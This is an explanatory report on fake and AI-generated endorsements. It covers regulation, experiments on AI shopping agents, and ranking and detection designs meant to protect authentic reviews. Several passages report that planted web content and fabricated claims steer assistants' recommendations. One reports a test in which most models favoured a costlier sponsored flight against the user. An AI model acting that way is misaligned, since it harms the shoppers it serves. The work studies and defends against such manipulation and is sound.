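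In April 2026, the FTC brought a case against the makers of TruHeight, a supplement that supposedly made children taller. According to Truth in Advertising's *Ad or Not*, the FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, including one about a 13-year-old daughter who had grown an inch, and that the company had bought more than 150 fake social media profiles. The FTC's final order imposes a $4 million judgment but suspends most of it once the company and its two principals pay $750,000, because they cannot afford the full sum. The order also covers unsupported health claims, so it is unknown how much of the judgment is for the fake reviews.

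In May 2026, federal and Illinois authorities sued Premium Home Service. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* summarizes the allegations that the company invented local repair businesses, posted five-star reviews of them with stolen photographs of real people, and employed no technicians. Both cases involve products or services that allegedly did not deliver what the seller promised, so they do not show whether the FTC would pursue fake praise for a good product, which the Consumer Reviews Rule also prohibits.

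The largest recent payment came from the retailer Shein, which agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million over allegations that it had misled customers about shipping times, product reviews and the origin of its cotton (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*). The order forbids Shein to suppress negative reviews. Shein did not admit liability and disputes parts of the FTC's account. The settlement shows that a platform can be liable for how it handles its own reviews, although reviews were only one of several complaints.

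### The Rytr order

The FTC has become more lenient towards companies that supply writing tools. Rytr, an AI writing assistant, had a feature that produced detailed reviews from very little input. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC originally alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature's likely only use was to deceive. A December 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any service that generates reviews or testimonials, but the FTC later set the order aside.

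A year later, on December 22, 2025, the FTC set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the agency concluded that the facts in the complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation without helping consumers. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) quotes the agency's objection to condemning a technology "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner."

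The new position has some merit, since a buyer with poor English can use the same tool to write an honest review. But the original complaint went beyond potential misuse. A tool that turns a few words into a detailed experience adds details the buyer never gave, and someone who produces tens of thousands of reviews cannot have tried that many products. The FTC could have let Rytr offer the feature while requiring it to limit volume or add no facts. Rytr is now under no such order, though a business that posts the fabricated reviews can still face penalties.

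### New York, the United Kingdom and the European Union

New York's law requires anyone who produces an advertisement to disclose conspicuously any synthetic performer they know it contains. A synthetic performer is a figure made with AI or other software that looks like a human performer but is not recognizable as any particular person. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law exempts the media that carry the advertisement, including online platforms.

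New York's law requires only a clear label, so an ad in which an AI-generated woman says a cream cured her eczema could comply with it and still violate the federal rule, because she never used the cream. The fines are also small compared with what a successful video can earn. Harry Chang says one AI-made supplement video earned him $67,420.

The UK's 2024 Act puts more responsibility on platforms. It prohibits submitting or commissioning fake reviews or reviews that hide an incentive. Anyone who publishes reviews must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to prevent and remove fake ones. This duty also covers information derived from or influenced by reviews, including average ratings. A list of blenders sorted by star rating arguably counts as such information, so the Act comes closer than the other three laws to regulating a ranking. It is less useful against a weeping woman's post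 in a feed, which viewers may not think of as a review.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Its best-known results on fake reviews came from investigations begun under the previous law. In January 2025, Google promised to put warnings on the profiles of UK businesses that used fake reviews to raise their ratings. In June, Amazon promised to penalize sellers who did the same, banning them where necessary. Google's warnings resemble the Yelp alerts that made people less willing to visit a café. Neither promise creates a general duty to demote products with suspicious praise, which He and colleagues thought would be the most effective deterrent.

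In the EU, the AI Act's transparency duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. People who use AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, and companies that supply generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to give suppliers until December 2 to add the marks if their systems were already on the market in August. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

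These duties only partly cover synthetic testimonials. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. A cloned celebrity clearly qualifies. A seller might argue that an invented woman does not, because she resembles no real person, but her kitchen and the product in her hand may look real enough to count. The separate duty to disclose AI-written text covers only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, so it would rarely apply to a product review. A platform that offers its own AI presenters has duties as a supplier, but one that only shows other people's videos does not have to rank labelled videos differently.

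### Rules aimed at the ranking

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, regulates ranking systems directly. Platforms must explain the main criteria by which they recommend content. The largest platforms must also offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce certain serious risks, including those their recommendation systems create. A regulator could use these duties to ask how often a platform promotes invented customers, but the law does not require platforms to demote them.

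In September 2026, the US FTC (2026) asked for public comment on whether its rule against impersonating governments and businesses should also address platforms' part in promoting impersonation scams. MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026) quotes the agency's complaint that platforms "profit from optimizing online ads for third parties", whether or not those parties are legitimate. According to Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads*, the FTC also objects that technology companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk."

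This is the problem the Meta documents describe, and a rule on it could apply to the system that decides who sees an ad. But a request for comment comes before even a proposed rule, and the rule concerns impersonation of businesses and governments. It would cover an ad that pretends to come from a bank, but not one in which an invented customer praises a real company's product, so platforms could go on optimizing ads with invented customers.

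## Experiments with AI systems that recommend products

Laws on fabricated endorsements mostly protect human readers, but software now often reads an endorsement before a person does. Some recommenders learn from the text of reviews, while AI assistants search for products, compare them and sometimes buy them on a shopper's behalf. Researchers can test both by changing the endorsements and keeping everything else the same.

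### Reviews as training data

In *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, Ziv, Unger and Geva used 56,593 English-language hotel reviews that 6,920 people posted on TripAdvisor between 2002 and 2012, before ChatGPT existed. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write two more versions of each review. For the polished version, the model rewrote the guest's text to match the guest's ratings. For the generated version, it worked only from the ratings and basic facts about the hotel and the stay.

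The recommender predicts ratings in three steps:

1. It represents each guest and each hotel as a list of numbers, which it learns from past ratings.
2. A language model turns the guest's most recent reviews, and other people's most recent reviews of the hotel, into further lists of numbers.
3. A neural network combines all the lists and predicts how many stars the guest will give the hotel.

The researchers held back each guest's latest rating and measured how far off the recommender's prediction was. They also mixed a hotel the guest had given five stars with 99 random ones and had the recommender rank all 100. It scored 1 if it ranked the guest's hotel first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and 0 if the hotel fell outside the top ten. Random ordering would score about 0.03 on average.

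| Reviews used in training | Reviews used in testing | Average error in stars | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.888 | 0.061 |
| Human | Human | 0.781 | 0.078 |
| Polished | Polished | 0.798 | 0.067 |
| Generated | Generated | 0.821 | 0.063 |
| Human | Generated | 0.781 | 0.077 |
| Generated | Human | 0.810 | 0.062 |

Human reviews reduced the average error by 0.107 stars compared with no text. Polished reviews achieved 84% of that reduction and generated ones 63%. A recommender trained on human reviews predicted just as well when the researchers replaced those reviews with generated ones. One trained on generated reviews still predicted less accurately than the one trained on human reviews, even when it was given human reviews.

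This makes it doubtful that human reviews helped because they contained facts missing from the generated versions. If that were the reason, the predictions should have become worse without the human text. The advantage seems to arise during training, perhaps because people's writing is more varied. The human reviews contained about 193,000 different words, and the generated ones about 18,000.

Asking GPT-4o-mini for warm, enthusiastic reviews also reduced the average error with generated text from 0.821 to 0.788 stars, although the model received no more information about anyone's stay. This closed about four fifths of the gap with human reviews, or a little over half by a measure that penalizes large errors more heavily.

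The study gives platforms a good reason to train on human-written reviews, but it is weak evidence for protecting authentic ones, because people may have written some of the TripAdvisor reviews as fakes. The polished reviews averaged 265 words and the originals 188, so GPT-4o-mini probably added details that guests never mentioned.

More importantly, every AI-written review in the study came with the original reviewer's rating, whereas a bought review usually comes with a false one. Suppose a hotel's guests would give it three stars on average, but a third of its ratings are bought five-star ratings. The recommender then learns from an average of about 3.7 stars, whether a person or a machine wrote the text. To measure that damage, researchers would have to add false ratings to the training data and test the predictions against honest guests' ratings.

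### Ratings and badges

AI assistants can shop in a mock store just as people can. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had AI agents choose among products on a mock shopping page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and badges, and estimated how each feature changed the product's value to the agent, U. In their model, the probability that the agent picks product i is

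P(i) = exp(Uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Uⱼ)

where j runs over all the products on the page. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop added 1.06 to a product's value, which multiplies its odds by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance of selection has odds of 1 to 9. With the badge, its odds become 2.9 to 9, which is a chance of about 24%. The table shows the same calculation for other features, always starting from 10%.

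| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

An extra tenth of a star let a seller raise its price by about a quarter with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third with Claude Sonnet 4 and two thirds with GPT-4.1 without losing sales. In Gandhi and colleagues' model of Amazon, fake reviews raised ratings by 0.7 stars on average.

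The random changes to ratings carried no information about quality, but the agents could not detect this, and in a real shop the higher-rated product is usually a sensible choice. But an agent that responds this strongly to ratings gives sellers a strong reason to buy them, and a reason to hide the payment. With the product's position held fixed, a seller who advertises openly loses a point or two, while one who secretly buys a slightly better rating gains five to ten. Labels on AI-made advertisements create the same problem with human viewers.

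Fake endorsements may also reach agents without lifting a product to the top of the page. In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma compared data on human shoppers with 7,000 sessions by agents using five models. The agents searched more widely than people did, and a low position did less to reduce the chance that they would inspect a listing.

### Claims of popularity and expert approval

Sellers can also write the endorsement into the product description. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents based on 17 models choose between two products, and added a sentence to one product's page. The sentence was a claim of popularity or expert approval, an offer of free shipping, or a warning that a newer version was available. Thirty people made the same kinds of choices.

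The most effective sentence was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. The researchers added this claim to each product in turn, so it was in effect a fabricated endorsement.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much a higher rating or an added sentence changed a product's chance of being selected. The last column comes from pairs with equal ratings and prices.

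| Who chose | Higher rating | Added sentence | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| People | 5.0 | 9.9 | – |

From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the effect of the added sentences on ordinary pairs fell by more than half, while the effect of a higher rating nearly doubled. A seller trying to influence the newer model would gain more by buying ratings than by writing slogans. But GPT-5 still favored the product with the slogan when ratings and prices were equal, as they may be for similar products. The trend was less regular among OpenAI's smaller models, where the effect of the sentences rose from about zero with GPT-4o Mini to 23.9 points with GPT-4.1 Mini, then fell to 8.8 with GPT-5 Mini.

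The human sample was small, and only the effect of the sentences was statistically significant. The agents' greater sensitivity to ratings is not necessarily a fault, since an agent with no other instructions has little else on which to base its choice. When the researchers told agents that the user distrusted experts, the effect of the sentences nearly disappeared. Such an instruction is an imprecise defense, because it also makes the agent disregard genuine expert advice.

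In a later poster that names Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, Allouah and colleagues report that agents again generally avoided sponsored products and favored those with high ratings and the shop's endorsement. The revised study also finds that newer agents are better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, but that an update can drastically change which products a model buys. All these models now have successors, so the direction of the effects is a better guide to current assistants than the size.

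Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured claims in money. They showed a model two equivalent products, added a sentence to one and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. GPT-4o accepted the following premiums for headphones:

- 1.3% for "Chosen by over 1,000 customers"
- 12.9% for a best-seller claim with over 10,000 customers
- 21.4% for a claim to be the number one best-seller, with over 100,000 customers

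On a $130 pair, these premiums come to about $2, $17 and $28. Claude Sonnet accepted premiums of only 0.4%, 1.8% and 8.0%, partly because it reacted more strongly to price. A seller that invents its customers can claim 100,000 as easily as 1,000, an option that an honest small firm doesn't have.

GPT-4o responded to whether a claim made sense. It accepted a premium of 21.6% for a coffee machine with a suitable expert recommendation, but only 1.9% for one that "audio experts" recommended. A fabricator could get around this by inventing suitable experts. Buecheler and colleagues treated every claim as true, and note that a claim can be plausible without being verified. They used only six pairs of products in each category, and rewording the task changed some premiums by about eight percentage points.

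*Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested models on tasks with correct answers, so it could measure mistakes. Tests that use equivalent products cannot do this, because choosing the more popular one is not a mistake. When models evaluated academic papers, adding a prestigious affiliation reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by as much as 32.5%, while changing the order of the options reduced it by only one percentage point. Claims of authority and popularity also made models less reliable in shopping tasks.

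Most of this research does not yet closely match what shoppers do. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that researchers have usually written the queries themselves and sent them to models through programming interfaces rather than the apps consumers use.

### Preference for machine-written text

AI assistants may also favor text written by an AI model, regardless of what the text claims. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), Laurito and colleagues gave models pairs of product descriptions, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which product to choose. The models consistently preferred the products described by a language model, though only slightly when that model was GPT-3.5.

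Later experiments show that rewriting product descriptions with AI can increase sales to agents. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the share of an iPhone cover by 23.6 points.

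These gains may come from better sales writing rather than a preference for machine-written text. Buecheler and colleagues compared 12 truthful versions of one description, and the premium that GPT-4o accepted ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. A language model wrote all 12, so the difference must come from the wording.

A fair test would use reviews, because product descriptions are not endorsements. Researchers could give an assistant a buyer's review in her own words and a version polished by AI with the same facts, then see whether it recommends the product more often after reading the polished one. If it does, reviewers would have a reason to use AI when writing for assistants and a reason to avoid it when writing for people, who trust a writer less when she discloses that she used AI. With assistants, someone who writes "good blender, bit loud" would then be at a disadvantage to both an honest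 buyer who used AI and a seller who invented a buyer.

### When a real and a fabricated endorsement say the same thing

China Central Television demonstrated with an invented wristband that fabricated text can change what assistants recommend. Buecheler and colleagues also cite research in which specially written web pages led commercial search assistants to promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. Each seller had a reason to do this, but as more did, the assistants recommended all the products less often, leaving every seller worse off. The CUHK model, in which such content can help good but little-known products, does not include sabotage of competitors.

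None of these experiments tested whether a model could separate a real endorsement from a fabricated one with the same wording. A model that sees only the text could not do so, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds of real after reading = odds of real before reading × P(text | real) / P(text | fabricated)

If real buyers and fabricators are equally likely to write a given sentence, the last factor is 1 and the sentence gives no evidence of who wrote it. A better language model would not help in that case. It could catch careless fakes, because their wording differs from that of real reviews, but sellers can use better models too.

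The assistant therefore needs information from outside the text. Suppose half of a product's reviews are fake, and the sellers refunded 60% of the fake reviewers but only 2% of the honest ones. Evidence that a reviewer had received a refund would lower the chance that her review was honest from 50% to about 3%. But a purchase record alone would not show refunds like those Amazon sellers paid through PayPal.

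An assistant can also look for agreement between sources. *SafeGEO* (2026) includes instructions that tell a model to be cautious about a strong claim that appears only in promotional material. This works if the other sources are independent, but the wristband had many articles that appeared to confirm one another. Proof of who published something is not enough either. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) describes RAGShield, a system designed to guard against an insider whose credentials are valid and whose documents pass every check of their origin, so it compares the claims with independent publications. An assistant could check a blender's noise level this way, but not whether a woman's sister forgave her for hiding her injections.

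Ratings from later buyers provide another kind of outside information, if the assistant uses them. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) simulated a used-car market in which AI sellers offered cars to AI buyers, and some sellers passed off poor cars as better ones. Only buyers could rate sellers, so the ratings were authentic. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations, while deceptive sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5.

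The buyers did not use this difference systematically, although they avoided many bad deals. When 9 of the 12 sellers were deceptive, those sellers earned only 10–17% of the revenue. In a market where half of the sellers were deceptive, a more skeptical setup cut those sellers' share by roughly 30%. Authentic ratings were useful evidence for these agents, but displaying them was not enough.

### Whom the assistant works for

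A company that runs an ad-funded feed can profit from a viewer's attention even if she regrets what she buys. A company whose assistant she pays for has more reason to care, because she may cancel. MIT IDE's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* contrasts an agent that the shopper brings along with a "bowling-shoe" agent, which she borrows from a shop or platform. The owner of a borrowed agent has an incentive to design it to benefit the seller or the shop.

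Advertising can give even a general-purpose assistant a similar incentive. Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) describes a test by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington in which the user's interests conflicted with the platform's. Of 23 models that helped people book flights, 15 favored a more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time.

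Allouah and colleagues found that agents avoided sponsored products, but this may be compatible with the flight test result. In their mock shop, the "sponsored" tag only described the product, whereas in the flight test the platform stood to gain from the sale. If that explains the difference, an assistant's skepticism about paid praise depends on the goals its operator gives it. An operator that earned money from a seller would also have less reason to check whether the seller's customers are real.

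*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, reports two experiments in which participants chose an eBook from a real catalog, using either an AI assistant or an ordinary search page. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), the experiments had 2,012 participants in total. Many more people chose sponsored books when the assistant actively promoted them than when a search page displayed them. But when participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, the researchers found no significant sign that the persuaded group valued its books less.

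Someone who wants to rank by results could take this as evidence that the persuasion did little harm. But a dollar is a low threshold, and a book worth two dollars to its owner meets it just as one worth twenty does. The experiments also tested an assistant's own sales talk, not endorsements from invented readers, so they don't show whether buyers would object to fabrication.

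## Methods for building authenticity into a ranking

A ranking system can rarely verify with certainty that an endorsement is authentic, but it can estimate the probability from purchase records, account histories and other evidence. The platform must then decide how that probability should affect the ranking.

### Five changes to the ranking score

Suppose a shop ranks blenders by their average star rating alone. Blender A has 120 suspicious five-star reviews, each with an estimated 0.1 probability of being authentic, and 80 ordinary reviews that average 3.9 stars, each with a probability of 0.9. Blender B has 90 ordinary reviews that average 4.3 stars, also with a probability of 0.9. The raw averages put A first:

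A: (120 × 5 + 80 × 3.9) / 200 = 4.56

B: 4.30

If each review counts in proportion to its probability of being authentic, B comes first:

A: (120 × 0.1 × 5 + 80 × 0.9 × 3.9) / (120 × 0.1 + 80 × 0.9) = 4.06

B: 4.30

The table compares this weighting with four other designs. S is a blender's ordinary score (here, its average rating), rⱼ is the number of stars in review j, and pⱼ is the probability that review j is authentic. The average of those probabilities, p̄, is 0.42 for A and 0.90 for B. The number λ sets how strongly authenticity affects the ranking.

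| Design | New score or rule | Blender A | Blender B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude suspicious endorsements | Average of rⱼ where pⱼ is at least 0.5 | 3.90 | 4.30 |
| Weight each endorsement | Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ | 4.06 | 4.30 |
| Add an authenticity term | S + λp̄, with λ = 1 | 4.98 | 5.20 |
| Limit inauthentic exposure | Highest average S that keeps exposure at or below 20% | First for 21% of shoppers | First for 79% |
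| Label without reranking | S, with a warning if p̄ is below 0.5 | 4.56, with a warning | 4.30 |

The simplest design excludes reviews that are probably fake. *Combat AI With AI* (Gambetti and Han, 2023) cites a figure of 4.3 million out of 19.6 million reviews that Yelp's software kept off businesses' main pages. Exclusion is weak near its cutoff. If the cutoff is a 0.5 probability of being authentic, a review at 0.51 counts in full and one at 0.49 doesn't count at all, so a seller whose fakes fall just below the cutoff needs to improve them only slightly.

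Weighting has no cutoff below which reviews are ignored, so many low-weight fakes can together change the ranking. A needs 46 five-star fakes to overtake B under raw averages and 412 under weighting. At $19 per fake review, which is what the Amazon seller in the earlier example paid, weighting raises the cost of overtaking B from about $900 to $7,800. If fakes cost a cent each, 412 of them cost about $4.

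Both designs can cancel what a seller gains from fake reviews, but only an authenticity term can leave the seller with a lower score than it would have had without them. A scores 4.56 + 0.42λ with its suspicious reviews and would score 3.9 + 0.9λ without them, so the reviews lower its score only if λ exceeds about 1.4. Some shops' rules already allow such a penalty. *The Impact of Platform Audits on the Manipulation of Online Reviews* (Liu, Oliveira and You, 2024) reports that eBay may demote all the listings of a seller who manipulates feedback, and that Taobao may lower the search ranking of the products involved.

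People who disagree about the value of authenticity would set λ differently. Someone who wants to ignore authenticity would set λ to zero. Someone who values it as a means would look for the λ that leaves buyers most satisfied, and someone who values it for its own sake would set λ higher and accept somewhat worse recommendations.

A limit on exposure fixes how much inauthenticity the platform will tolerate. In the example, the shop multiplies each blender's share of first-place showings by its expected share of inauthentic reviews (0.58 for A and 0.10 for B) and keeps the total at or below 20%. This is equivalent to subtracting a penalty, μ(1 − p̄), and adjusting μ until the ranking meets the limit. A regulator could understand a 20% limit more easily than a value of λ. But the platform estimates the probabilities itself, so it could meet a strict limit by overestimating how many reviews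 are authentic. It could also use its whole allowance on the inauthentic reviews that earn it the most money.

A platform can label AI content and let users decide how to treat it. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* reports that YouTube will label videos with significant AI use even when their creators don't disclose it. Creators can dispute a label unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or the file contains a record confirming that AI generated all of it. Since labels can reduce clicks, a platform that doesn't want them to affect its ranking would have to predict the clicks each video would get without a label.

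In a social media feed, the endorsement is often the post itself, so a platform can multiply the post's whole score by its probability of being authentic. In the earlier example with X's weights, the plain review scored 0.0416 and the synthetic testimonial 0.1364. If their probabilities of being authentic are 0.9 and 0.1, the scores become 0.0374 and 0.0136, and the review ranks higher. The platform should multiply only positive scores. If a post scores −0.05 because viewers are likely to report it, multiplying by 0.1 raises the score to −0.005, which moves the suspected fake up.

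### When the suspicious reviewers are real buyers

If the 120 suspicious reviewers really bought blender A, loved it, and asked an AI model to turn their notes into full sentences, their reviews are authentic. Giving them the same 0.9 probability as the others would raise A's weighted average to 4.56 and rank it first. Instead, each counts one ninth as much as an ordinary review, and A drops below a blender whose buyers liked it less. The seller loses sales without having cheated, and the 120 customers lose most of their influence on the ranking, probably without finding out.

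Even a detector that identifies AI text perfectly can cause this injustice. Suppose real buyers wrote 600 of a shop's 1,000 reviews by hand and 300 with AI, and sellers used AI to invent the other 100. The detector correctly flags 400 reviews as AI text, but 300 of them are authentic, so a platform that wants to protect authentic endorsements should count those 300 as false positives. A flagged review in this shop should have a 0.75 probability of being authentic, not 0.1. With that figure, A's weighted average is 4.51 and it keeps first place.

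The two blenders swap ranks at a probability of about 0.34, so a shop with only a rough estimate may not know which to put first. The 120 reviews may also have a common origin, in which case A's rating should be either 3.9 if the seller bought them or 4.56 if it didn't, not the weighted average of 4.06. Checking a few of the reviewers for refunds would provide evidence about the rest, so the shop should do that before it reranks anything.

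### Purchase records

Ranking systems can use purchase records to exclude invented customers, whom readers have little chance of spotting. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, found that people who tried to tell real product reviews from AI-generated ones were right 50.8% of the time, about the same as chance. General-purpose language models did no better. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they verify purchases reliably.

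Refunds defeat that verification, as they did on Amazon. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about one in eight verified five-star Amazon reviews in a 2023 collection is part of a pattern that strongly suggests coordinated recruitment.

Verifying purchases probably works better against fake complaints than against fake praise. A seller who refunds a reviewer of its own product gets most of the price back as revenue, but a seller who pays for a verified attack on a competitor gives that competitor a sale. Attacks are cheaper where reviewers don't have to prove a purchase. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) examined 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a business review site. In the week after OpenAI released a new model or cut its prices, unverified reviews became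 more negative than verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. New models accounted for most of the change.

Lerman and colleagues suspect that firms use AI to attack their competitors. They add that Trustpilot, which removes about 6% of reviews as fake, may be better at catching fake praise. Better AI models might also have helped genuinely unhappy customers write complaints. The changes were small, and the study cannot show how many reviews AI wrote. Still, it gives platforms a reason to estimate the probability that a review is authentic separately for praise and complaints, because a purchase record is stronger evidence of authenticity for a negative review than for a positive one.

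### Text detectors

Specialized software can recognize AI-written text much better than people can. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested four detectors on human-written passages from before 2020 and on matching passages by four AI models. The table shows the results for 200 Amazon reviews, with the range across the AI models in the last column.

| Detector | Human reviews wrongly flagged | AI reviews missed |
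|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.5% | 0–0.5% |
| OriginalityAI | 1.7% | 0–1.6% |
| GPTZero | 2.4% | 0.5–5.0% |
| RoBERTa (open source) | 30.6% | 25.5–51.0% |

Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold on the same passages they used to test it, so the table shows the detectors at their best. In a sample of 200 reviews, a rate of 0.5% represents a single review, so the true rate could be nearly 3%. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution set a "policy cap", the largest share of human text it is willing to flag wrongly, and then adjust the threshold to stay below it. With a cap of 0.5%, only Pangram detected AI text reliably.

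Even Pangram's result does not address the distinction a ranking system needs to make. *Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) came closer by testing whether software could identify academic peer reviews that AI had written from scratch without flagging those that a person had written and AI had polished. Four general detectors did little better than chance, but a fifth did well.

Duarte and colleagues' own method, Sem-Detect, extracts the claims in a review and compares them with the claims in AI-written reviews of the same paper. Different AI models tend to make the same points, while people make more unusual ones. The method misclassified fewer than 3.5% of polished human reviews as AI-generated. But the share of AI-generated reviews it caught fell from 91% to 65% when the researchers used new AI models and prompts.

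A shop could test a suspicious blender review by generating twenty reviews of the same blender and checking whether the suspicious one adds anything to them. A remark that the lid cracked in the dishwasher probably would. But many honest reviews are one line long and contain nothing unusual, and a dishonest seller can invent details like the cracked lid.

Text is also easy for writers to change, a weakness that no improvement in detectors can remove. In Nautilus' *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, the economist Brett Hollenbeck points out that people who sell reviews have a strong financial incentive to write ones that pass Amazon's filter.

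### Networks of shared reviewers

It is harder for sellers to hide who reviews their products. Amazon has millions of customers, so two ordinary products rarely have many reviewers in common, whereas sellers who recruit on Facebook draw on the same small group. He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, used this difference to identify products with bought reviews:

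1. They treated each product as a point in a network and linked two products if they had a reviewer in common.
2. They measured each product's place in the network, including how often the products linked to it were also linked to one another.
3. They trained a classifier on 80% of the products, using their record of which sellers had recruited reviewers on Facebook.
4. They tested it on the remaining 20%.

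| Information used | Products classified correctly | Products with bought reviews caught | Other products cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 83.9% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81.1% | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| All of these | 86.0% | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The text-based method cleared the largest share of innocent products but missed almost half of those with bought reviews. The network-based method caught about 80% of them and would be harder to evade, because a seller would have to find new reviewers, not just change the wording. The last column is less certain than the one before it, because some of the "other" products may also have had bought reviews, with recruiting that the researchers never saw.

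An accuracy of 86% is too low to justify banning sellers. The table's figures imply that about 43% of the test products had bought reviews. If only 100 of a shop's 1,000 products had them, the full classifier would catch about 83 and wrongly flag about 107 of the other 900, so most of the flagged products would have no bought reviews. He and colleagues recommend demoting suspected products rather than banning their sellers, partly because of such errors. They also warn that bans could tempt sellers to buy fake reviews for their competitors. Demotion also creates this temptation, but to a lesser degree.

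Overgoor and colleagues published the newest result of this kind in June 2026. Using only public data, their method found 92.2% of the recruited reviewers whom researchers had independently observed. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that sellers had promoted in the Facebook groups. Outsiders such as journalists and regulators could therefore check a shop's enforcement without access to its private records. However, the 92.2% figure doesn't measure how many honest reviewers the method would flag.

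Network analysis is less useful against invented customers like the weeping women. Such a customer may appear in a single post from an account with no history, which leaves no suspicious links to find.

### Provenance records and proof of personhood

Pictures and videos can carry a record of how they were made. The best-known standard, Content Credentials, attaches information to the file, such as the name of the AI tool that generated it. The record is useful only if platforms keep it. In a test republished by the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with such a record on eight platforms. None kept the record on the video, and only YouTube gave any sign that the video was artificial.

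Labelling has since improved unevenly. In an audit in October 2025, Indicator found that five platforms had labelled only 169 of its 516 AI-generated posts. When Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos, LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything made with OpenAI's models.

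Even perfect records would show only how someone made a video, not whether the speaker ever used the blender. Proof that an account belongs to a person also can't show that an endorsement is authentic. The recruited Amazon reviewers were all people, and someone who passes an identity check can rent out her account afterwards. But such proof can make large numbers of accounts expensive. PPC Land reports that the fake engagement in the NATO centre's 2025 test cost about €252. If each of the roughly 30,000 accounts behind it had required a different person, each paid €1, the same order would have cost about €30,000.

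### Limiting each rater's influence

Restricting the number of fake accounts also makes it possible to limit the damage they do without deciding whether any particular endorsement is fake. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), describe an algorithm called the influence limiter. For each person who receives recommendations, it works as follows:

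1. When someone rates an item, the system records how much her rating changes its prediction of what the recipient will think of that item.
2. If the recipient later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made its prediction more or less accurate.
3. It adds any improvement to the rater's credit and subtracts any damage.
4. On the next item, it reduces her influence so that the most damage she could do is no more than her credit plus a small allowance, c/n.

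Each rater can therefore do at most c/n of net damage, measured as prediction error, so an attacker with n fake accounts can do at most c in total. With c = 10 and n = 10,000, each account starts with an allowance of 0.001.

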